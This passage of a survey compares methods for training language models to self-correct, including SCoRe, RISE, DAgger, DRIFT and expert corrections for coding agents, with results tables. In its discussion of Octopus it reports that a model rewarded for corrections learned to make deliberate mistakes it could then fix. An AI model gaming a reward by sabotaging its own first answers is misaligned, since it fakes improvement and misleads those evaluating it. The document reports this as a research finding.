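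Stage I and the progress bonus each seem to prevent a complete collapse. With either one alone, the model kept about half of the gain, while the plain method, with neither, did not improve the gap between attempts.

The last row is the most relevant to the dispute over supervised training. The model went through Stage I as usual, but in Stage II it imitated its own successful traces instead of learning from rewards. Its second-attempt accuracy was 6.0 points lower than with full SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which STaR and on-policy reinforcement learning improved at similar rates on single answers. They conclude that on-policy samples are especially important for correction, where a model can earn high rewards without learning to correct.

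The STaR version still gained 2.2 points between attempts, as much as the version without Stage I and more than any of the purely supervised runs on MATH. It fell short mainly in overall accuracy. Replacing REINFORCE with STaR also removed the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of on-policy data. The run with stale first answers, described in the previous section, comes closer to isolating it, and its gain fell to 0.2 points.

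Kumar and colleagues report one result for each version, and most of the differences are small. If the other gains are about as uncertain as SCoRe's, the difference between 4.4 and 2.2 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. The gain fell with every change, which is stronger evidence than any single difference.

### More attempts and acknowledged limits

SCoRe trains a model to correct itself once. To see whether the skill extends to further revisions, Kumar and colleagues let three models make ten attempts at each MATH problem. The base model's accuracy fluctuated but never rose above that of its first attempt. The model trained with Pair-SFT stopped improving after its second attempt. The model trained with SCoRe improved slightly after its second attempt and then leveled off. Kumar and colleagues think this is probably because the answers the model has to correct become less like those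 in training with each revision.

SCoRe's developers trained with no more than two attempts because of limits in their computing infrastructure, and they recommend training with more. They would also like to merge the method's two stages, which require multiple training runs. SCoRe may have another limit. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that models trained with their version of SCoRe gave up right answers when challenged about as often as the base models did.

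### Methods that followed

SCoRe needs a separate instruction before the second attempt, whereas *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to check and correct themselves within a single response. The model writes a solution and then a verdict on it, and tries again until the verdict is "correct".

The first stage of S²R is SFT on a few thousand examples. Each example contains up to three of the model's own failed solutions, each followed by a check, and ends with a correct solution. The model learns to imitate the checks and the final solution but not the failed ones. Ma and colleagues cite SCoRe's finding that SFT usually fails to teach valid correction, so they use this stage only to introduce the behavior. They then apply one of two forms of reinforcement learning. The outcome-level form rewards only a correct final solution, while the process-level form rewards every correct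 solution and every check that reaches the right verdict.

| Accuracy on 500 MATH problems | Before training | After SFT | After outcome-level reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% |

The jump from 51.0% to 81.6% is weak evidence of better correction, because fine-tuning the same model on long solutions from a stronger model raised it almost as far, to 80.2%. The more relevant gain is the 2.8 to 5.4 points that reinforcement learning added in the last step. Ma and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led Qwen2.5-Math-7B to correct a larger share of its wrong answers and spoil a smaller share of its right ones. Some of the added accuracy may still come from extra practice at solving problems, since this stage used about 10,000 more training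 examples.

Ma and colleagues also tried an offline form of reinforcement learning, which needs less compute and collects the attempts before training rather than during it. Its average score on seven mathematics tests was within 1.2 points of the online version's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about equal for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In S²R, rewards therefore helped even when the mistakes came from a slightly earlier version of the model.

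Researchers have also begun rewarding agents for their judgments. *ReSeek* (2025) trains a search agent that can pause to judge whether the information it just found is useful. A scoring program compares that information with the known answer, and the agent gains or loses reward depending on whether its judgment matches the score. This is meant to give the agent feedback during the search, because a reward for the final answer gives little information about which step went wrong.

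A more basic obstacle is that successful corrections may be too rare to learn from. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to the responses of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that answers questions about images and had already been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model then corrected a wrong answer in only 0.3% of cases. Prompting a model to correct itself during reinforcement learning produced successful corrections in less than 1% of samples.

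Octopus makes more of these examples by recombining the model's own outputs. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, each with a first solution, a marker and a second solution. Pairing every first solution with every second one gives 64 combinations, which can include a wrong first solution from one response and a right second solution from another. Octopus chooses a balanced mix of successes and failures from these combinations for training.

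Octopus applies the idea behind Pair-SFT to reinforcement learning. The model did not write the second solution in each pair in reply to the first, so the combined examples are partly off-policy. Unlike Pair-SFT, Octopus uses fresh outputs throughout training and also learns from failed revisions.

Ding and colleagues saw the same collapse as Kumar and colleagues. When they rewarded only the final answer, accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical. When they used a reward that favored corrections, the model learned after about 200 steps to make mistakes it could then correct. They solved this by separating the two solutions, much as SCoRe does. In the first stage, the updates use only the second solution, and a KL penalty restrains the first. In the second stage, the updates also use the first solution, but only when both solutions are right or both are wrong. Without this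 restriction, a successful correction would also reinforce the mistake before it.

They measured average accuracy on seven tests:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| SFT only | 63.4% |
| Octopus without recombined pairs | 67.4% |
| Octopus with randomly chosen pairs | 68.6% |
| Octopus without its first stage | 69.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 responses per problem | 70.7% |
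| Full Octopus | 71.7% |

The low score for SFT is weak evidence against supervised training, because Ding and colleagues used only 10,000 examples, mainly to teach the response format. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer. Octopus scored 1.0 point higher and took 28% less time per training step, because the model wrote only half as many responses. Choosing pairs for their correction value also worked better than choosing them at random. But most of the improvement over the base model did not require special training in correction.

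Tang and colleagues separated the attempts in another way. In their task, the model sees a chart and writes a program to reproduce it, then revises the program after receiving either the resulting image or an error message. The model still has to work out what is wrong with a chart that looks slightly off, although this is not intrinsic self-correction because it receives external feedback.

Tang and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of a group of outputs for the same task. Usually, each output has its own first program, so an output with a good first program can score above average even if its second program only repeats the first. Tang and colleagues instead gave all eight outputs in a group the same first program, so a revision scored well only if it was better than the other revisions. The model wrote these shared programs as it trained, so it practised correcting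 its current mistakes.

They scored the match between the charts out of 100, and measured the average change on charts that the model could draw at both attempts:

| Training | Second program repeats the first | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate first programs | 46.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% | +0.21 |
| Shared first program | 16.8% | 14.4% | 8.4% | +0.72 |
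| Shared, then separate | 21.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | +0.55 |

The combined version kept most of the ability to correct mistakes and had the highest final score, 86.0. When Tang and colleagues added a reward for the first program and a bonus for improvement to its second stage, the model repeated its first program in 81.1% of cases. SCoRe's method of rewarding both attempts and adding a bonus therefore does not work in every setting.

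MM-ReCoder also shows that SFT can teach a model to revise its programs, and that reinforcement learning can then make those revisions improve the score. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 successful revisions by a much larger model. Afterward it rarely repeated its first program, but its revisions lowered the score by 0.54 points on average. After reinforcement learning, its revisions raised the score by an average of 0.30 points.

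The final benefit was again small. A version trained only on single attempts scored 84.3 with one program, while MM-ReCoder scored 83.5 with its first and 84.8 with its second. MM-ReCoder's score rose to 86.5 by the fourth attempt and then stopped improving, which resembles SCoRe's plateau.

### Direct comparisons with supervised training

Theory does not settle whether reinforcement learning is necessary. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) argue in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* that SFT cannot teach self-correction, but their argument covers only demonstrations without errors, so it does not apply to correction traces.

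The most useful recent experiment comes from Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*. They trained two models on mathematics problems with several methods and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems and three of general questions. Each model had up to five attempts. After a wrong answer it received a message saying so, and after a right one the test ended. The scores are the share of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over the six sets:

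| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| SFT on five-turn traces | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| STaR, two turns | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| SCoRe, two turns | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| UFO, five turns | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT, five turns | 60.5% | 55.6% |

UFO, another online reinforcement learning method, discourages repeated answers. Both UFO and SCoRe beat the two ordinary supervised methods on each model. SCoRe and STaR are the closest comparison because both were trained on two turns, and SCoRe led by 2.3 points on Qwen but only 0.4 on Llama.

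The advantage also depended on the type of question. Qwen scored 46.9% with SCoRe and 46.7% with five-turn SFT on mathematics, but 67.9% and 63.2% on general questions. Some of the general tests were multiple-choice, where a model told it was wrong can just pick another option. Mu and colleagues found examples of this blind guessing and suggest that it helped UFO, especially with Llama. The scores also combine better first answers with better corrections, so they don't measure self-correction alone.

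DRIFT itself complicates the case for reinforcement learning. It samples sequences of attempts once, from the model before training, and then uses SFT. The difference from ordinary SFT is that each sequence τ gets a weight based on its return R, a score that is higher when the model reaches a right answer in fewer turns and repeats itself less:

w(τ) = exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the sequences for the same problem. Mu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a sequence with a return of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a return of 0. The model then learns to imitate only the last answer in each sequence, with the earlier attempts and feedback as the prompt. The weights come from the objective that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes, but DRIFT is an approximation because the model imitates only the last answer.

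With this method, supervised training on old samples matched UFO to within half a point on both models. The data contained the model's own earlier mistakes rather than its current ones. Practice on current mistakes is therefore not essential, at least when a model is told that its answer was wrong, though it may still help. Mu and colleagues note that DRIFT can only strengthen behavior that appears in its initial samples, and they got a modest further improvement by collecting new samples partway through training.

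## The case for supervised training on the learner's own mistakes

DRIFT's results fit an idea older than language models. On this view, imitation teaches correction poorly when the examples show someone else's mistakes, but well enough when they show the learner's own. The learner can do without a reward for each new attempt as long as it has a better answer or action to copy in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

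The idea comes from work on driving and robotics, where researchers trained programs to copy an expert and saw small errors grow into large ones.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings almost always show the car in the middle of the road. If the program lets the car drift toward the edge, it reaches a position the recordings don't cover, so it steers badly and the car drifts further.

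Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice at any one step, in situations that the expert reaches. When the learner acts alone on a task of T steps, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average.

For example, suppose a learner errs with probability ε = 1/1,000 at each step in familiar situations, but errs at every step after its first mistake. In a task of T steps, it has T chances to make that first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and on average half the steps remain when it does. It therefore makes about εT²/2 mistakes on average. A second learner starts with the same error rate but can recover, so its rate stays at ε even after a mistake, and it makes εT mistakes on average.

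| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes, no recovery | Expected mistakes, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

Each doubling of the task nearly quadruples the first learner's mistakes but only doubles the second's.

### DAgger

To train a learner of the second kind, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
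2. Let the learner act, and record every situation it reaches. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps so that the learner doesn't get hopelessly lost.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's choices to all the earlier data, and train the learner again on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version that does best on a validation test.

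The training is still ordinary imitation, and only the source of the situations has changed. The learner's mistakes now add at most uTε to the total cost, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over right afterward. In the example, the second learner loses one step per mistake, so u is 1. If getting back on course took five steps, u would be 5, and the bound for a 100-step task would be 0.5 mistakes, compared with 10 for expert-only data.

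The advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If even the expert can't repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also doesn't guarantee a small ε, because the learner may be unable to copy the expert well in every situation it reaches. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, and the training loss of a neural network generally isn't convex.

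Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a program learned to steer from the screen image. When it trained only on a human's laps, it kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that copied it often got stuck against one. With DAgger, the program also got stuck there in early rounds, but the expert's labels then showed it how to get out.

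A third test was closer to text generation. The program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. Accuracy was 83.6% after training with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because only a small part of the input depended on the program's earlier guesses. By contrast, when a language model revises an answer, much of its input is its own text.

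### Expert-only data may not be so bad

The T²ε bound describes the worst case, and language models may avoid it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the total error of expert-only imitation can also grow in proportion to T. The proof requires the learner to minimize the negative log-likelihood, to use the same parameters at every step, and to be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. The expert must also always choose the same action in the same situation.

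The choice of loss matters because the log-likelihood of a run adds up over its steps, so a long demonstration carries more information than a short one. Under these conditions, labels on the learner's own states can't improve the worst case without further assumptions. If the expert's choices are partly random, the error can again grow with T², though it can stay linear if mistakes are recoverable.

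Language models already use this loss and share their parameters across steps. But a small model probably can't represent a much larger teacher exactly, and teachers usually sample their outputs at random. The theorem also concerns the learner's overall performance, and a learner that copied a flawless expert perfectly would perform very well without ever learning to correct anything. Foster and colleagues themselves expect training on the learner's own states to help in practice, in ways current theory is too coarse to explain.

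### How RISE works

Qu and colleagues applied DAgger's idea to language models by treating a whole answer as one action. The situation in which the model acts consists of the problem, its earlier attempts and the retry messages. Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on multi-turn examples from a more capable model. Qu and colleagues call this "knowledge boosting" and added it because models with 7 billion parameters often failed to follow the instructions for retrying.
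2. Let the current model attempt each training problem, at most once in the first round and twice in the second. It gets a retry message after a wrong answer and stops after a right one.
3. If the last answer is still wrong, get a better one. In the main version, a stronger model such as GPT-3.5 reads the whole exchange and writes five answers, and RISE keeps the best. In the teacher-free version, the learner writes 16 answers itself, and RISE again keeps the best.
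4. Train on the recorded answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.
5. Repeat from step 2. Each time, training starts again from the base model and uses the data from all rounds so far.

The fourth step uses reward-weighted regression, which maximizes the average over the training exchanges of

Σ log π(ỹₜ | sₜ) · exp(rₜ/τ)

where the sum runs over the turns t. Here sₜ is the situation at turn t, ỹₜ is the recorded answer, rₜ is its reward (1 for right and 0 for wrong), and τ sets how strongly the reward matters. If τ is 1, a right answer gets about 2.7 times the weight of a wrong one. DRIFT later used the same exponential form to weight whole sequences of attempts. Every weight is positive, so the model imitates wrong answers too, only less strongly. In Qu and colleagues' tests, this worked better than discarding the failures.

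The plain formula favored easy problems, where most rewards are already high. The revised formula therefore measured each reward relative to the average for its problem. If τ is 1, a right answer gets a weight of about 1.1 on a problem that 90% of attempts solve and about 2.5 on one that 10% solve.

### What RISE achieved

The main tests gave the model five turns on each GSM8K problem, and the model's score came from a majority vote over its five answers. For comparison, Qu and colleagues also took a majority vote over five first answers that the same model wrote separately:

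| Model and training | One answer | Five turns | Five separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B before training | 10.5% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B after boosting | 32.9% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama2-7B after one round | 35.6% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama2-7B after two rounds | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama2-7B, SFT on correct teacher answers | 27.4% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
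| Mistral-7B after one round | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |

After two rounds, Llama2 gained 17.7 points over five turns. Mistral gained 23.9 after one.

The SFT run tested whether the stronger model's answers alone were enough. It used the correct teacher answers from RISE's data as direct answers to the problems, without the failed attempts, and the model gained only 6.6 points over five turns. However, this model never saw a retry in training, so the run doesn't isolate the value of the learner's own mistakes. The boosted model is a closer comparison because it did train on multi-turn examples, which came from a more capable model. Its gain was 6.3 points, and rose to 15.1 after one round of training on its own mistakes. That round also added data, which may account for part of the rise.

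The teacher did not have to be good at correcting itself. GPT-3.5 improved only from 66.4% to 71.0% over five turns, but it could solve many of the problems its students had failed, so it still gave them useful answers to imitate.

On MATH, the results were weaker for Llama2, which rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, the same as it scored with five separate answers. Mistral rose from 6.7% to 18.4%, nearly twice its score with five separate answers. The skill also carried over unevenly to other problems. Over five turns, a Llama2 model trained on MATH rose from 19.3% to 32.6% on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K barely improved on MATH, from 4.3% to 4.4%.

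Each exchange in RISE's basic data ends once the model gives a right answer, so the data contain no examples of what to do after one. STaR's wrong-to-right traces also lacked such examples, and the model trained on them changed many right answers to wrong ones. The Llama2 model from RISE's first round did better, changing 12.3% of right answers to wrong ones between the first two turns and 3.9% between the last two.

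Qu and colleagues then tried adding a turn after each right answer. The five-turn score fell from 50.7% to 46.2% when the extra turn repeated the answer word for word, but was 51.1% when it gave a different correct solution. Traces that follow one right answer with another may therefore do less harm if they don't teach the model to copy.

### How much of the gain is correction

Majority voting can hide harmful revisions. In one example, someone plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days and 5 don't grow, leaving 25. The trained model answered 25, 25, 35, 25 and 25. The third answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but the majority vote was still 25.

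Voting raises accuracy even when the model corrects nothing, since random errors tend to cancel out. After two rounds, voting over five separate answers raised Llama2's accuracy from 37.3% to 51.0%. Voting over RISE's five sequential turns reached 55.0%, which is 4.0 points higher. For Mistral, the difference was 8.6 points. These differences are the better estimate of what correction contributed.

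Those scores come from tests in which the model had to retry even after answering correctly. When each run stopped at the first correct answer, Llama2 reached 68.4%.

The teacher-free version tests learning from one's own mistakes most directly, because it uses no boosting phase and no stronger model. Its results were much weaker. After one round of training, Llama-3-8B improved from 65.6% to 73.8% over five turns, a gain of 8.2 points. Before training, it already gained 7.2 points over five turns, so most of the benefit of training came from better first answers. Five separate answers scored 80.7%.

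Qu and colleagues report a teacher-free gain of 6.6 points for Mistral, but the scores in the same row of their table are 36.8% and 39.5%, a gain of 2.7. If the printed gain is right, the first score should be 32.9%. If the scores are right, training reduced Mistral's gain from 5.3 points to 2.7. Either way, the five-turn score of 39.5% was below the 44.4% from five separate answers. Qu and colleagues expect more rounds to help but lacked the computing resources to run them. They ran each experiment once and give no error bars for these scores.

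### Testing whose mistakes matter

Qu and colleagues found that after one round on GSM8K, training on improved answers to the learner's own attempts beat training on expert data alone. The expert-only model's training loss fell, but the improvement didn't carry over to new problems.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with this view. They trained each of two models on exchanges built from the other's mistakes:

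| Learner | Source of mistakes | One answer | Five turns | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 35.3% | 59.2% | +23.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | 38.2% | 62.7% | +24.5 |
| Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | 35.6% | 50.7% | +15.1 |
| Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 45.2% | +18.1 |

Mistral did better when trained on Llama2's mistakes than on its own. Training on Mistral's mistakes gave Llama2 a lower final score, but only because its first answers were worse, and it gained more over the five turns. Qu and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's mistakes are more informative and that a stronger model's mistakes may be too hard for a weaker one to learn from. If so, the mistakes don't have to be the learner's own. Perhaps they only have to be similar, and two 7-billion-parameter models might make similar mistakes on grade-school problems.

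Artificial mistakes may not be similar enough to a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple synthetic tasks. Models sometimes caught their own errors and then repeated them. They were significantly worse at correcting their own errors than the inserted ones, even when the inserted errors provided good coverage of the errors the model made itself. Wu and colleagues offer this as a reason why on-policy reinforcement learning succeeds, but it is just as good a reason to try supervised training on real mistakes.

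### Expert corrections for software agents

Errors have more opportunity to compound in agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this in agents that fix software bugs. They converted each agent's history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the histories of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with those of student models that had already trained on its runs. The gap narrowed slightly over the first 10 turns, widened sharply until about turn 30, and then kept growing.

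As a remedy, Lauffer and colleagues start each training run with the student in control. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes the task. The expert gets the history in its own format, with no hint that another model wrote it. They keep the run only if the final code passes the tests.

They then mask the student's turns, so the model still reads them as context but the training loss covers only the expert's turns. The model therefore learns what the expert did after the student's mistakes without learning to repeat those mistakes.

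In one of these runs, a program for checking files ignored a setting to skip some of them. The student spent 29 turns rereading the same few source files without finding the cause. The expert took over, found it within a few turns, wrote a script to reproduce the bug and fixed it, but never said that the earlier search had gone wrong. Training on such runs can teach an agent to recover from a mistake, but not necessarily to notice or report it.

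Under DAgger, the expert would supply one action at each of the student's turns. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the expert finish the task. They can then check the outcome with tests, but they lose DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

The two students were based on Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and both had already learned from some of Claude's runs. Claude was also the expert for the larger student, while a 32-billion-parameter open model was the expert for the smaller one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the corrections raised the share of issues resolved by a relative 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger, compared with training on expert runs alone.

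For the 32-billion-parameter student, the results were:

| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| The same 2,961 runs, without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The 13% relative gain is the difference between 34.4% and 39.0%, or 23 issues. That is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it could be partly luck. The smaller student also gained, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

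Mixing corrected runs with complete expert runs worked better than using either alone, presumably because the student still needs to see how to do a task well from the start. Lauffer and colleagues also found that later switches to the expert seemed to help more, but the differences are too small to show a trend. The student resolved 31.0% of the issues when the switch came in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30, a range of eight issues.

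The number of solved issues doesn't measure recovery directly, and an analysis of the failures gives little sign of it. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the unsuccessful runs. Among those that ended without a submission, the agent was stuck in a loop in 53.7% of cases after training on the best mixture and 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert runs. The corrected runs often show an expert breaking out of such a loop, so one would expect training on them to make loops less common. The improvement may have come from something other than better recovery.

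### The student's own successes can do harm

Lauffer and colleagues also trained each student on its own complete runs that had passed the tests, an approach close to STaR's. This did little for the smaller student and severely reduced the larger one's performance.

Masking had a similar pattern, making no difference for the smaller student. Without it, the share of issues the larger student resolved fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, and nearly all the benefit of the expert's corrections was lost. Without masking, the model also learns to imitate the turns that the expert had to make up for. It is unclear why the smaller student was unaffected.

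A run can pass the tests even if many of its steps were pointless. On easy tasks, agents sometimes got stuck in a loop and still succeeded. A few such runs can have a large effect on training because they contain many nearly identical actions. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. This removed only 8.5% of the runs for the smaller student and 3.6% for the larger. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of issues, the smaller student resolved 13.3% before training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it, so the few runs that the filter removes were enough to make training harmful.

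In these experiments, the learner's own text was useful as context for a correction, but training the learner to imitate that text was often harmful. RISE still trains the learner to imitate its own answers, including wrong ones, but gives the wrong ones less weight.

### Labeling every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The student or the teacher, chosen at random, takes each turn, and the teacher takes a smaller share of turns as training goes on. The teacher also writes the action it would take at every turn, including the student's, and the student learns to imitate all of these actions.

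Li and colleagues used DAgger to train students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which resolved 27.3% and 29.8% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than those of the closest competitor, on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. They argue that weak students often fail early when they act alone, so the teacher ends up labeling hopeless situations. On this account, training should not start with only the student's own states, and the teacher should first lead the student through some successful runs.

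DAgger also beat both SFT on the teacher's runs and reinforcement learning with GRPO. The comparison with GRPO is less even, because Li and colleagues ran GRPO on 293 tasks chosen for moderate difficulty, while 2,338 were available for training. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. It beat SFT and GRPO but was only about as good as on-policy distillation.

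DAgger is limited as a way to teach correction because its training target at each turn is the teacher's action, which doesn't show what was wrong with the student's. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) raises this objection and proposes training agents to explain their mistakes as well as imitate the corrected action. RISE partly avoids this problem by keeping each failed answer in the context for the next one, but the teacher's new answer doesn't have to explain the failure.

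### When corrections of the learner's own mistakes fail

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against this view. It studies a method in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is also given a worked solution. The student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

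They first checked whether the teacher could recover from the student's errors. They cut off the student's answers just after a mistake and had the teacher continue. With the worked solution, the 4-billion-parameter teacher recovered in 88.5% of cases, compared with 66.0% without it. But teachers of three sizes, when asked to judge similar unfinished answers, flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of those with errors, even with the solution. The teacher could reach the right answer without identifying the mistake, perhaps by following the solution.

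Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections of the students' own errors. The students became better at predicting the corrections, but none of the versions recovered more often when they had to continue from an error without help. More correction data sometimes reduced accuracy on other problems. This was a pilot experiment, but it met the condition that the mistakes be the learner's own.

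Teaching token by token may be part of the problem. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes training a student on problems it currently fails, with a teacher that predicts each next token of the student's answer. Once the answer contains an error, the teacher is predicting how a flawed solution continues, and its guidance can reinforce the flaw. The student moved closer to the teacher during training, but its accuracy on new problems fell. Training directly on the reference solutions didn't help either, and in a single run it lowered accuracy by 11.7%.

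The way the corrections are made may explain why RISE and the expert corrections for software agents got better results than these methods. In RISE, the teacher writes a complete new answer after the failed one, so it doesn't have to continue a flawed line of reasoning. In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the expert can run the code and see what is wrong. Both also rely on a more capable model to supply the corrections. RISE did much worse without one, so its success may depend as much on the quality of the corrections as on the mistakes being the learner's own.

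## The case for traces written by other models

The third view is that a model can learn to recover from mistakes by training on examples it didn't write, provided the examples show recovery clearly and there are enough of them. Mistral's success with Llama2's mistakes already suggested this.

If this view is right, Kumar and colleagues tested a weak kind of trace. Their traces did not have to explain the error, and in Pair-SFT the second solution was not written in reply to the first. The model was also trained on them only after it had learned to write solutions straight through. Better results with other models' traces would count against the broader claim that imitation cannot teach correction, but would not contradict their main conclusion.

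### Errors and retractions in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put corrections into a model's pretraining data. They used computer-generated word problems that resemble GSM8K but need only simple arithmetic and no common-sense knowledge. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of others, and the most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before the ones it depends on.

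At the start of each step in a solution, a program inserted a mistake of this kind with probability p, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It could insert several in a row, so the average number of mistakes per step was

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, that is one mistake for every correct step. All the pretrained models saw the same amount of text, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest problems in the first column below needed 23:

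| Training | 23-operation problems | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Pretraining with errors, p = 0.2 | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Pretraining with errors, p = 0.5 | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Error-free pretraining, then the lightest fine-tuning on errors | 63.3% | 85.2% |
| Error-free pretraining, then the best light fine-tuning | 79.0% | 92.9% |
| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 96.9% |

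Nobody inserted errors at test time, so any mistakes the models retracted were their own. But the inserted mistakes were the same kind as the models' own, which is hard to arrange outside a synthetic setting.

Training on so many mistakes did not teach the models to make them. With p = 0.2, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Most steps in the training text were still correct, and the wrong ones varied widely, so a correct step was usually still the most probable. Leaving the mistakes out of the training loss made little difference, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' larger software agent lost most of its gain when the mistakes were left in. Since the models rarely retracted anything, some of their gain may have come from getting more steps right the first time.

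Ye and colleagues also tested whether detecting mistakes was enough. They trained a small detector to predict, from the internal activity of the model trained on error-free data, whether that model was ready to compute a quantity. The detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the steps where the model went wrong. Deleting the flagged steps and sampling new ones raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%. Correcting mistakes therefore seems to require more than detecting them and trying again.

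The skill was also hard to add after pretraining. Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, barely helped and sometimes did harm. Ye and colleagues therefore advise developers to include corrections in the pretraining data. But full fine-tuning worked when it used as much text as pretraining, so the obstacle may be how much the model has to change rather than when it is trained. SCoRe also improved correction in an already pretrained model.

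The amount of training might also explain why Wu and colleagues gained so little from inserted errors, though neither group tested this.

Crude traces can teach a model to correct its mistakes, but only if the errors in them are infrequent. Realistic mistakes take a lot of work to write, so Ye and colleagues tried fake ones. They took a later step from a correct solution, inserted it too early and marked it as an error, although the model could sometimes have computed it at that point. At an error rate of p = 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, about the same as with genuine errors at that rate (94.9%). At p = 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below error-free training.

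### Backtracking as preparation for reinforcement learning

Traces can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

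Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches before this training, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that demonstrated chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance. That training strengthened Llama's checking and backtracking, but other habits in the examples, such as setting subgoals, faded.

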